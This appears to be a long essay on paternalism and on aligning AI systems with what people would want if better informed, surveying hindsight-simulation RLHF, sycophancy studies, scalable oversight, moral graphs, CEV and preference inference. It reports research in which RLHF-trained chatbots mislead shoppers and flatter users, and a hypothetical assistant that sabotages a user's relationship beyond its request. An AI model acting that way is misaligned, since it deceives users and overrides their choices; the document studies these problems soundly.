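If you can ask the person, you seldom need a theory of her true self. You can call from the kitchen that there is no orange juice and offer lemonade. The neighbour can tell the woman what the village is like, which is safer for her than letting him choose, and a decision aid can inform a patient without anyone guessing her values. An adviser can still abuse this by mentioning only the facts that favour the farm. If he wouldn't want her to find out how he selected them, he is steering her choice.

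Sometimes there is no time to ask. Mill imagines a man about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. If you can't warn him in time, Mill says you may pull him back. He thinks this hardly infringes the man's liberty, because liberty consists in doing what you desire, and the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Berlin rejects that definition, since a tyrant could then make his subjects free by training them to want less. It seems better to say that you did interfere with the man, for a good reason, and only until you could tell him about the bridge. If there is only a risk that the bridge will collapse, Mill thinks you should warn him and then let him cross.

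A person with advanced dementia may never again be able to weigh up a decision. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described Margo, who has dementia and seems happy. Suppose that years ago, when she could still decide for herself, she asked not to be treated for a fatal illness if she developed dementia. She now has such an illness and says she wants treatment. Doctors and lawyers have traditionally followed the earlier wish because she understood what she was deciding. But she had never lived with dementia when she made that request. She now has that experience but can no longer weigh up the decision, so Mill's test, which requires both, doesn't settle which wish to follow.

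In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues gave cases like this to 1,445 Americans. Participants imagined that they themselves, their best friend or a stranger had developed Alzheimer's disease and now wanted the opposite of what they had wanted before. When the person had once wanted to refuse treatment but now wanted it, 78 per cent would treat the stranger and 77 per cent the friend, but only 59 per cent would want treatment for themselves. When the person had once wanted treatment but now refused it, 64 per cent would withhold it from the stranger and 54 per cent from themselves.

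So people give their own earlier judgement more authority than they give anyone else's. They were also more likely to think that a stranger with dementia was still his true self than to think they would still be theirs. Those who thought the true self remained usually deferred more to the present wish. This difference may be because people know their own reasons better than a stranger's. Still, someone deciding for a relative should remember that the relative might have wanted her earlier instructions to count for more than an outsider would think. It would help to ask her while she can still answer, particularly about what should happen if she later seems happy and changes her mind.

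Overruling a person who has understood the facts and still says no takes much more justification. Her refusal is also evidence of what she truly wants. If Ron hears why medicine B won't cure him and still refuses A, he may have a reason that his doctor hasn't thought of, such as a bad reaction to A years ago. The woman may turn down the farm because of something about herself that she can't easily put into words. Her friend would need to explain why he trusts his guess about what a wiser version of her would want over the answer she gave after hearing his whole case. Even then, he would have shown only that he was probably right about what she would want, not that he may act on it. A parent can justify pulling a small child out of the road by the immediate danger and by how little the child understands. The friend has no similar justification for canceling the woman's lease, since she is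 an adult and could rent a cottage for a few months to see whether he is right.

People can also give permission in advance. Jack might ask a friend to hide his cigarettes and to ignore him if he begs for them back. If Jack begs that evening and the friend refuses, the friend is going against what Jack says then, but he is following a request Jack actually chose to make. Without that request, the friend could still be right that a wiser Jack would want the cigarettes gone, but he would have to explain himself to the actual Jack, who wants them back.

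## What happens when AI systems are trained on better-informed judgement?

Jack's friend can ask him the next morning whether he is glad the cigarettes stayed hidden, but developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) seldom wait that long before asking for a rating. Some researchers have tried showing raters what happens to people who take an AI's advice. Others have compared experts' ratings with the public's, or asked the public to vote on which of two values is wiser.

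### Rating advice after seeing the result

A shop's chatbot can please a customer by helping her choose well or by raising her hopes. If she rates it before her new television arrives, both may work equally well. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that RLHF can therefore teach chatbots to mislead people, and they propose a remedy called hindsight simulation:

1. A customer talks to the chatbot, which can see details of three products that she can't.
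2. She buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television she bought has the resolution she needs. It doesn't rely on what the chatbot told her.
4. An evaluator who knows the conversation and the outcome says which of two chatbots served the customer better.
5. Developers train the chatbot on these judgements, as in ordinary RLHF.

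The two methods differ in whose expectations determine the rating:

Rating before the outcome: Σₛ b(s) × U(s)

Rating after a simulated outcome: Σₛ P(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, and U(s) is how good the purchase would be for the customer in that state. b(s) is the probability she gives s after talking to the chatbot, and P(s) is the probability the simulator gives it. Suppose a television is worth 1 to her if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't, and this one doesn't. If the chatbot makes her 95 per cent sure that it does, she values it at 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A simulator that reads the specification values it at −1. The simulator can also make mistakes, but what the chatbot tells the customer can't cause them, so the chatbot has no incentive to mislead her.

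Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the error from simulating only N steps ahead. The simulation's comparison of two chatbots differs from a comparison based on the whole future by at most γᴺ⁺¹ × R / (1 − γ), where R is the most that one step can add or take away and γ, a number below 1, is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, the whole future can be worth at most 10, and the error is at most about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. The proof assumes that the distant future matters less and less and that the customer's preferences never change.

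Liang and colleagues tried the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the simulator and the evaluator, so the training used no ratings from people. To check that it was a fair substitute, they asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same shop as the model every time. This is reassuring for simple purchases, but ten scenarios is a small sample, and the majority's preference doesn't show how many people disagreed.

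Each simulated shopper had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. Leaving without buying scored 0, and buying something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if the only two 8K televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, the first scores 1 and the second about 0.77. The table shows the results for one version of the smaller chatbot.

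| When the evaluator judged the chatbot in training | Shoppers' satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average score of their purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate judgements left customers very satisfied but with unsuitable televisions. In one example, a chatbot trained this way recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest 8K model, although the details it could see didn't give a resolution. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 one. Even a weak simulator removed most of the problem (last row of the table).

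Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online, half of whom used each version. Each person played a shopper in one of ten scenarios, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

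| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. People who used the second chatbot and gave higher first ratings also tended to have made better purchases, but first ratings were not reliably connected to purchase quality among people who used the other chatbot.

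The study gives good evidence that people rate advice differently once they know whether it was true. It gives much less evidence about wants that are harder to state. The researchers told each participant what to require and counted any product without it as a failure, so the experiment couldn't detect changes in what a person wants. A real buyer might find after a month that she can't see the difference between 8K and 4K from her sofa, and be glad she bought the cheaper set. Or she might come to care about picture quality only because she now owns a good screen.

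Changes of taste could cause trouble if developers simply waited for later ratings. Suppose a chatbot advises the woman in the city to move to the farm, and she rates the advice five years later. If she rates it highly, the chatbot gets the same reward whether the farm suited her or changed her tastes. Over many users, training could favour advice that changes people so that they approve of it over advice that suits them as they are.

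Simulation has an advantage here because the woman could judge a simulated five years on the farm by her present tastes. She would learn about the winters without having lived through them and got used to them. She would, however, miss whatever she could learn only by living there. This hardly matters for televisions, but for a farm it might be best to collect both her judgement of the simulation and the judgements of people who moved, and to look closely at where they disagree.

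### What users approve of in practice

Users of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, can give its answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down, so the company has a large record of what people like at the time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search more than 500,000 rated conversations for ones that might lead users to believe something false, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. For instance, some users had Claude write every message they sent to a romantic interest, along with instructions such as to wait three or four hours before replying.

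Users gave a thumbs up to a larger share of these risky conversations than of conversations in general, for all three kinds of risk. But approval was well below average when there were signs that users had already acted against their values or adopted someone else's. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

This resembles the drop in ratings among the shoppers, but it is weaker evidence. Sharma and colleagues didn't follow the same people before and after they sent their messages. They also often identified harm by the user's regret, which partly selects for users who would give low ratings. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

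Users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings. In about fifty conversations, people adopted ideas such as elaborate surveillance conspiracies, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most kept their false beliefs and, like Fred with his convincing glass, may never find out, so asking them again in a year might not help. A simulated outcome could help by showing an evaluator what the user hasn't discovered, but only if the simulation is accurate.

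In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. But even a rare pattern can affect training if developers reward whatever users approve of.

Developers don't usually train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is the part of RLHF that predicts which answers people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over the user's judgement, and sampled 32 answers to each. They then used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select the highest-scoring answers from larger and larger batches. The share of selected answers that took over the user's judgement hardly changed as the batches grew. So the preference model did not seem to favour such answers as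 users had, but it did not select against them either.

The AI that graded these answers was unreliable, sometimes grading two replies with the same advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained on those grades might learn to sound more polite without changing its advice.

High approval doesn't always show that something went wrong. Sharma and colleagues accept that it could reflect a lasting wish to defer, and that deferring needn't go against a person's values. A man too busy to write to his landlord may want a finished letter and never regret sending it. To tell him apart from someone who will later wish he had written his own letter, a developer would need to ask both of them some time after the letters were sent.

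Flattery raises the same problem. In experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in 2025, people rated flattering replies as better and placed more trust in the AI that gave them. As Kelley and Riedl (2026) note in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, the flattery also led people to see themselves as more in the right in their own quarrels and made them less willing to repair the relationship. They are then poor judges of the advice, because it has changed the views they judge it by.

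An assistant that knows its user could give better advice or more effective flattery. Kelley and Riedl tested this by adding invented user profiles (age, job, personality and similar details) to prompts for nine AI models. The models generally became more comforting and deferential. They became less likely to accept the user's description of a problem when giving personal advice, but more open to the user's position in debates. In longer debates with one of the models, it abandoned its position more often when the opponent argued from personal experience. Another AI model scored all the replies, so the study measured how the assistants behaved, not what users thought of them.

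Kelley and Riedl also wrote 250 scenarios in which a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference. In one, someone loves extreme workouts but needs to build up slowly to avoid injury. The scenarios describe the long-term goal as what the user genuinely wants, so an assistant gets credit for supporting it. That is fair to someone like Jack, who wants to quit smoking. But a climber might understand the risk to her knees and still think the hard routes are worth it. An assistant trained on such scenarios could learn to treat her considered preference as a lapse.

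### Trained readers and ordinary readers

Developers could also ask people with more experience of the subject. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared expert and lay judgements of AI writing. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. They gave three AI models the same instructions and sample passages. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then read pairs of passages, one by a person and one by an AI, and picked the better-written passage. The readers didn't know which passage was by the AI, and no writer judged their own work.

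The researchers also tried a second kind of AI writer. They took 30 of the living authors and fine-tuned, or further trained, a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on each one's complete works.

They report their results as odds ratios, which can make a preference sound stronger than it is. If readers choose the AI's passage with probability p, the odds in its favour are p / (1 − p) and the odds in favour of the human's are (1 − p) / p. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, which is (p / (1 − p))². An odds ratio of 1.87 therefore means that readers choose the AI's passage 58 per cent of the time. The table converts the results for writing quality in this way.

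| AI writer | Readers | Odds ratio | Chose the AI's passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given instructions and samples | Trained writers | 0.13 | about 27% |
| Given instructions and samples | General public | 1.82 | about 57% |
| Fine-tuned on the author's books | Trained writers | 1.87 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned on the author's books | General public | 5.42 | 70% |

So the two groups disagreed about the ordinary AI writing, and a developer's choice of raters would have determined whether training encouraged it. Trained writers, unlike the public, marked down passages that software could recognise as AI-written, apparently in part because those passages contained more clichés. Like the wine tasters, the two groups may have noticed different things, or noticed the same things and judged them differently.

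The experts also agreed with one another much more than the public did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the trained writers' agreement about the quality of the ordinary AI passages was 0.41, and the public's was only 0.08. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the public's low score to varied tastes, but many people could also have chosen almost at random. Showing the same readers the same pairs a month later would be one way to find out. If their choices stayed the same, the disagreement would come from real differences in taste, and an average rating would describe hardly any of them well.

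A system for ordinary readers should be trained on ratings that suit what they want from it. Someone who wants a story to enjoy tonight is better served by her own ratings or those of people like her. She isn't making a mistake if she doesn't mind a phrase that has bored a novelist for years. An expert's ratings are more useful to her if she plans to send the story to a magazine, because editors will judge it more as the expert does.

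Someone who reads AI stories every night may eventually get as tired of their clichés as the trained writers are, as Hume would have expected. The trained writers' ratings would then predict her own later reaction. Developers could test this by giving ordinary readers fifty such stories over several weeks and checking whether their ratings move closer to the trained writers'. If they don't, the case for overruling these readers is weak. If they do, developers still have to ask whether someone who reads one story a month will ever reach that point.

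Developers may not always have to choose between the two groups' preferences. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned models' writing to the human writers', and those models had learned from the authors' published books, not from either group's ratings. However, the human writers were imitating someone else's style in a short passage, and the AI models are no longer current. The same 28 people also wrote the human passages and gave the expert ratings, so their taste influenced both sides of the comparison.

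### Using experts as the answer key

Expert judgement can also test whether novices are able to supervise an AI that knows more than they do. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested looking for tasks, such as those in medicine, on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get good answers out of the model without expert help, and experts then mark the results. Researchers call this "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. It is meant as practice for a time when no human expert can mark the answers.

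Samuel Bowman and colleagues carried out an early version in 2022, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People answered difficult exam questions, and questions about stories they didn't have time to read properly. They could discuss each question with a chatbot that was often wrong. With its help, they did better than either they or the chatbot did alone, although nobody had told them when to trust it.

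Later researchers asked whether novices judge answers better when two AIs argue. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models defend opposite answers about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. By contrast, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported the same year in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training a model on novices' approval made it better at convincing people that its answers were right without making the answers more accurate.

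These experiments can show that a novice was misled because the questions have answers that don't depend on her. Anyone who has read the story, for example, knows who stole the necklace. The experts' judgement is evidence of the right answer, though their answer key could contain mistakes. It would make less sense to use the trained writers' favourite passages as an answer key for the public, since that would count every difference in taste as an error. Local people could check what an AI told the woman in the city about bus services and winter roads, but they couldn't determine how much she values quiet.

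### Voting on which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose a way to find wise answers to questions of value without first deciding who the experts are. Their alignment target is a "moral graph", a map of values in which arrows lead from one value to another that people consider wiser in a particular situation. They tested it with 500 Americans chosen to represent the population by age, sex and politics.

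Each participant picked one of three questions someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. The third is about the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. An interviewer run on GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, then asked the participant what the chatbot should take into account.

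If a participant answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the interviewer asked about choices they had made in their own life and what they had paid attention to. The interviewer then turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to look for when choosing. The list leaves out anything that matters only as a means. If you are choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, you need one that is open, but only the wish for somewhere intimate would go on the card. About 97 per cent of participants got a card.

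Participants next judged which values are wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count value B as wiser than value A for someone if that person no longer needs A in that situation once they have learned to choose by B. B might clarify what was important about A, or balance it against something else. GPT-4 wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers added an arrow from the old value to the new one. Participants agreed, for example, that helping someone put their own understanding into words is wiser than handing them a list of different viewpoints.

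Finally, the researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages. It gives a value more credit if the arrows leading to it come from highly ranked values. Suppose thirty people think A is wiser than B, and ten other people think D is wiser than A. Although A has the most direct votes, PageRank passes most of A's credit on to D. In its standard form, it gives D about 47 per cent of the total, A 34 per cent and B 18 per cent. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then asking that person the same question.

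The method assumes that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B. That is often reasonable, but the thirty people who voted for A never compared it with D, and some of them might have rejected D. Klingefjord and colleagues found that the assumption seemed to hold over one step, but they say it needs more testing.

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought their own value was placed fairly. That is impressive for a subject like abortion, but people can be pleased with a process even if its results are no wiser than before.

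In 60 conversations, participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in those conversations was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers counted votes from more participants, it rose to the top under PageRank, but it slipped slightly when they counted only direct votes. So a value common among people who had faced the decision gained ground under PageRank, even though nobody gave those people extra votes.

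This is a single value on a single question. The experienced people's 60 conversations produced twenty different values, and "Informed Autonomy" came up in only about thirteen conversations (22 per cent). The trial also didn't test whether girls in that position would be better off with advice based on this value.

The stories are a further reason for caution, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each move from one value to another look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They accept that its biases may have affected the votes. It would help to show other participants an equally persuasive story in which someone moves from the supposedly wiser value to the other one. If they approved of that move too, the original votes would show mainly that GPT-4 writes convincing stories.

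If the votes passed that test, they would support a modest version of the old argument for experienced judges. Mill's version requires the novice to agree with the judge after having the same experience. In the trial, people agreed after reading a few paragraphs about someone else's change of mind. Reading a story is much easier to arrange, and a novice can recognise a good point without living through an unwanted pregnancy, but a story can convey only part of the experience.

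By 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues hadn't trained a model on a moral graph and didn't know whether users would like one, though they were working on a larger version. Sharma and colleagues report that Edelman and others argued in 2025 that rankings and plain text are too crude to represent people's values in training, so developers need more structured descriptions. Researchers could test whether such descriptions lead to better advice by asking people to rate the advice when they receive it and again some months after acting on it. If someone's two ratings differed, researchers would also need to find out what had changed for that person.

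## Can an AI be aimed at what people would want if they knew more?

Someone who rates a chatbot's advice six months after taking it has learned only what those months happened to teach her. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed aiming an AI at what people would want if they had learned far more than that. He had in mind a superintelligence, an AI so much more capable than humans that its first goals might shape everything that came afterwards. He thought it should begin by working out humankind's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and had become better people by their own standards.

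### What the AI would extrapolate

The AI would model people's minds in as much detail as it needed and predict how their wishes would develop under four changes:

- They know more, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- They think faster, which Yudkowsky takes to include thinking better. Someone who has designed an elaborate system of ropes and sticks to reach a banana might, after another week's thought, prefer a method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.
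- They are more the people they wish they were.
- They have "grown up farther together". The AI shouldn't predict who you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell, because living with others is part of what makes people kinder.

The third change goes well beyond giving people information. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, although he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. More facts about Steve might not stop Fred. But if his hatred faded, as he wishes it would, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

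This is easy to agree with because we would rather Fred didn't kill anyone. Suppose instead that Fred pities Steve, thinks pity is a weakness, and hopes to become ruthless enough to kill him. The same rule now seems to favour the murder, unless Fred would stop admiring ruthlessness as he learned more. Yudkowsky expects that most people's wish to be better would lead them towards kindness, but admits that he is relying on intuition.

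He uses three terms, which he calls ad hoc, for things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy. *Spread* is unpredictability. If the woman in the city would end up wanting the farm in only some of the ways her life might go, her volition about farms has a lot of spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want a banana if you had one but would complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with a wish at a short distance, need long education and argument before one at a medium distance seemed obvious, and find one at a long distance incomprehensible. If spread and muddle get too high, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

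Distance matters for ordinary assistants too. *The self-unalignment problem*, a post about serving people whose own motives conflict, describes asking an AI to choose a holiday for you and your partner. The AI simulates years of your private thoughts and concludes that you stay with him only because you are afraid of living alone. So it books somewhere horrible, to provoke a quarrel that will end the relationship. It may even be right about what you would eventually want, but it has gone far beyond your request. In another example, you ask an AI to make you more productive at work, and it does so by making you stop caring about friends, family and art. That AI does what you asked but neglects almost everything else you care about.

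Yudkowsky thinks a human friend should not behave like the first AI. In everyday life, he says, we shouldn't extrapolate someone's wishes beyond the point where they would readily agree, because we predict badly and are too fond of meddling. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a very powerful machine. A genie wouldn't be helping Fred if it explained why his wish would be fatal and then granted it because he told it to stop arguing.

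### Why people would have to agree

The word "coherent" means that the AI acts on a wish only if many people's extrapolated selves share it and few firmly oppose it. Strong and settled wishes count for more, so a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one of 10 per cent. Where the extrapolations diverge, the AI should keep people's options open and wait for them to decide.

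Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we already have.

Yudkowsky revised his design for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) before he finished the paper, and left both versions in. CEV's first task is to work out what people would want in place of CEV, which might be a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all. Rules that demand broad compromise could make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design with something better, so he moved these rules out of the starting design and into the set of arrangements that people might choose later.

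An AI could avoid the need for agreement by giving each person what that person's own extrapolated self wants. But people's wishes affect one another, so somebody would have to write rules for how they interact, and people would have no procedure for later changing those rules or replacing the whole arrangement. A collective system, by contrast, could decide to let everyone go their own way. Yudkowsky adds that a six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated each infant separately might produce a strange super-infant.

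Better-informed people might still disagree, but Yudkowsky thinks that many quarrels rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which they would give up. When everyone's wishes are combined, hatreds also tend to cancel out, because two hostile peoples want opposite things, while the wishes of those who care about both sides add up.

Critics reply that better-informed selves may still disagree, as the two readers of the hermit's memoir did, and that a person's mood can affect which arguments they come to trust. The discussion of Oleg Trott's post *Alignment*, which proposes telling an AI to do what a chosen person would have wanted after careful thought, includes many such objections. One participant accepts that extrapolation couldn't produce a single best answer, but says it could still produce a very good one. If people would love many possible worlds compared with this one, the AI could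 pick one of them at random.

This is a sensible answer when people's improved selves rank good outcomes differently. It doesn't help when some of them think an outcome is bad. Yudkowsky imagines that, even after extrapolation, 5 per cent of people would reject any arrangement that lets others affect them without their consent. The other 95 per cent might love such an arrangement, and the AI would have to disappoint one group.

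### The reasons for it, and its author's doubts

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue against relying on moral rules to guide a machine that might determine the future. They imagine a genie that enforces whatever moral theory it is given, precisely and for ever. If told to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one blissful experience. It might satisfy people's desires by rewiring everybody to want nothing except to lie on the ground. They recommend theories based on idealised preferences as a promising alternative, because human values are too complicated for anyone to list.

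Another of Yudkowsky's reasons is that the people who write the list may have bad values. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that the law protected black people everywhere, and he thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. If programmers in 1800 had been able to fix their values in a machine permanently, nobody could have corrected those values later. Our own values may look as bad to later generations, who he suggests might condemn keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school.

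He also asks what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a moral mistake. He would want them to ask what they would value if they knew more, and to include everybody else in the extrapolation, rather than write their own commandments into it. They would want him to do the same, so he takes the advice himself. This is a good argument for not giving programmers special authority, though it doesn't show that the extrapolation would work.

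Yudkowsky himself worries that perhaps only 20 per cent of people would become kind when extrapolated. The other 80 per cent might then allow anyone with a computer to create conscious minds and torture them, since the majority would lose nothing by it. He considers a selfish majority a real possibility, but refuses to guard against one with a bill of rights because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He also worries that a simulation detailed enough to predict a person might itself be a person.

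As a safeguard, he considers a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. The judge's job would be difficult. A judge from 1800 who saw our world might reject it because of the very things that had improved. But a judge told to ignore feelings of horror may approve something that really is horrible.

Yudkowsky doesn't accept the constitutive claim about the result of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He says CEV would have "no moral authority", and that if its result conflicted with his views, he would have no duty to change his mind. He sees it as the fairest starting point a programmer could choose. He also warned that he might scrap the idea within a year. *The self-unalignment problem* treats CEV as a promising response to people's inner conflicts, but one that nobody has specified well enough to turn into code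 and training objectives.

### Learning from people who make mistakes

To predict how someone's wishes would develop, an AI first has to identify their current wishes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) addresses a small version of this problem. Programs that infer preferences usually assume that people choose well apart from random slips. Such a program would wrongly infer what Harsanyi's smoker, Jack, wants, as would an economist who looked only at his choices. The program in the paper infers what a person likes together with any false beliefs or weak self-control.

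In their main example, Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. This makes little sense if she steadily preferred the café, or if she wanted doughnuts from the start, since another branch of the doughnut shop was slightly closer.

Hyperbolic discounting, a model of impatience, can explain Alice's route. In its simplest form, a reward that is *d* steps away feels worth only 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. Suppose doughnuts are worth 10 to Alice and the café meal is worth 21. The closer branch is three steps away, the shop on her route is four, and the café is six. When she sets out, the café feels worth 21/7 = 3, the closer branch 10/4 = 2.5 and the shop on her route 10/5 = 2, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the shop door, the doughnuts feel worth 10 and the café, still two steps away, feels worth only 21/3 = 7,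 so she goes in, although she hadn't planned to.

Beth has the same tastes but knows this about herself. She can avoid the shop by taking a longer route to the café. If that route takes seven steps, the meal feels worth 21/8, or about 2.6, which is still more than the closer branch feels worth, so she takes it. An observer who knew nothing about temptation might think she liked walking.

The program works backwards from the route. It calculates how likely each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs and self-control is to produce that route. From Alice's walk it infers that either she chooses almost at random, or she prefers the café and failed to foresee the temptation. She can't prefer the café by too much, because with these numbers a meal worth more than 30 would have got her past the door. Beth's detour has another possible explanation if a noodle shop has closed, since she may have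 wanted noodles and not known about the closure.

Evans and colleagues also gave the program data on three trips by the same person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The program estimated a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café. A program that ignored weak self-control would have inferred that she preferred doughnuts, because she chose them more often. Three trips are very little evidence, so 59 per cent seems suitably cautious.

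They then showed 120 people earlier trips to the café and asked them to explain walks like Alice's and Beth's. The participants gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. The program's explanations are therefore similar to those people give when they judge one another. But Alice is invented, so the explanation of her behaviour couldn't be checked with her.

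### Why behaviour isn't enough

The program could make sense of Alice because its designers had told it which mistakes to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an AI can't work out from behaviour alone which mistakes a person makes. They divide a person into two parts. A reward function, R, scores each thing she might do by how much she wants it. A planner, p, turns those scores into behaviour and includes all her skills and errors. The AI sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both parts.

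Suppose a woman always chooses coffee over tea. At least three explanations fit perfectly.

| Score for coffee | Score for tea | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | She takes whatever has the highest score. |
| −1 | 0 | She takes whatever has the lowest score. |
| 0 | 0 | She takes coffee whatever the scores are. |

In the first row she likes coffee, in the second she hates it and always acts against her own preferences, and in the third she doesn't care. Watching her for another year wouldn't help, because all three explanations predict that she will choose coffee every time. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any set of scores fits any behaviour if you pair it with a suitable planner. They also apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the AI does for her, some set of scores that fits everything it has seen would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

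When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that preferring simplicity doesn't solve the problem. You can get the second row from the first by adding two minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple. A realistic account of the woman would be longer than any row in the table. It might say that she loves coffee, drinks too much when she is tired and underestimates how badly it makes her sleep. A preference for simplicity would favour the crude explanations over this one. Armstrong and Mindermann call some of their results semi-formal. The argument also depends partly on which programming language you use to measure length, but it would be odd if people's true wants depended on that choice.

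The AI couldn't settle what she wants just by asking her, because what she says is also behaviour. Somebody who always defeated her own purposes would say "I like coffee" when she hated it. We rightly dismiss this possibility at once, but we do so because of what we already assume about people. A brain scan, which CEV might use, would help more because it could show how she reaches her decisions. But it still wouldn't show which processes are wants and which are errors, since Jack's craving and his resolution to quit, for example, are both in his brain.

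Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs what they call normative assumptions, which observation can't supply. The usual one is that people choose randomly but favour better options:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, E[U(c)] is how much the person can expect to like it, and β is how reliably they choose. If β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows, they get closer to always choosing the best option. This model rules out the woman who hates coffee and always drinks it. But it gets Jack's preferences wrong, because he makes the same mistake every day.

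Adding known weaknesses, as Evans and colleagues did, works better for Jack if the list is right. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that researchers may leave out important weaknesses. They suggest assuming instead that people make good use of limited time and mental effort, which could explain many biases at once. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely hard in practice. They propose starting from the fact that people often agree about who is being irrational. If nearly everyone who knows Jack thinks his smoking is a lapse, an AI could learn from that agreement. But liberals and conservatives each tended to find their own values in a stranger's true self, so observers may agree only because they share values.

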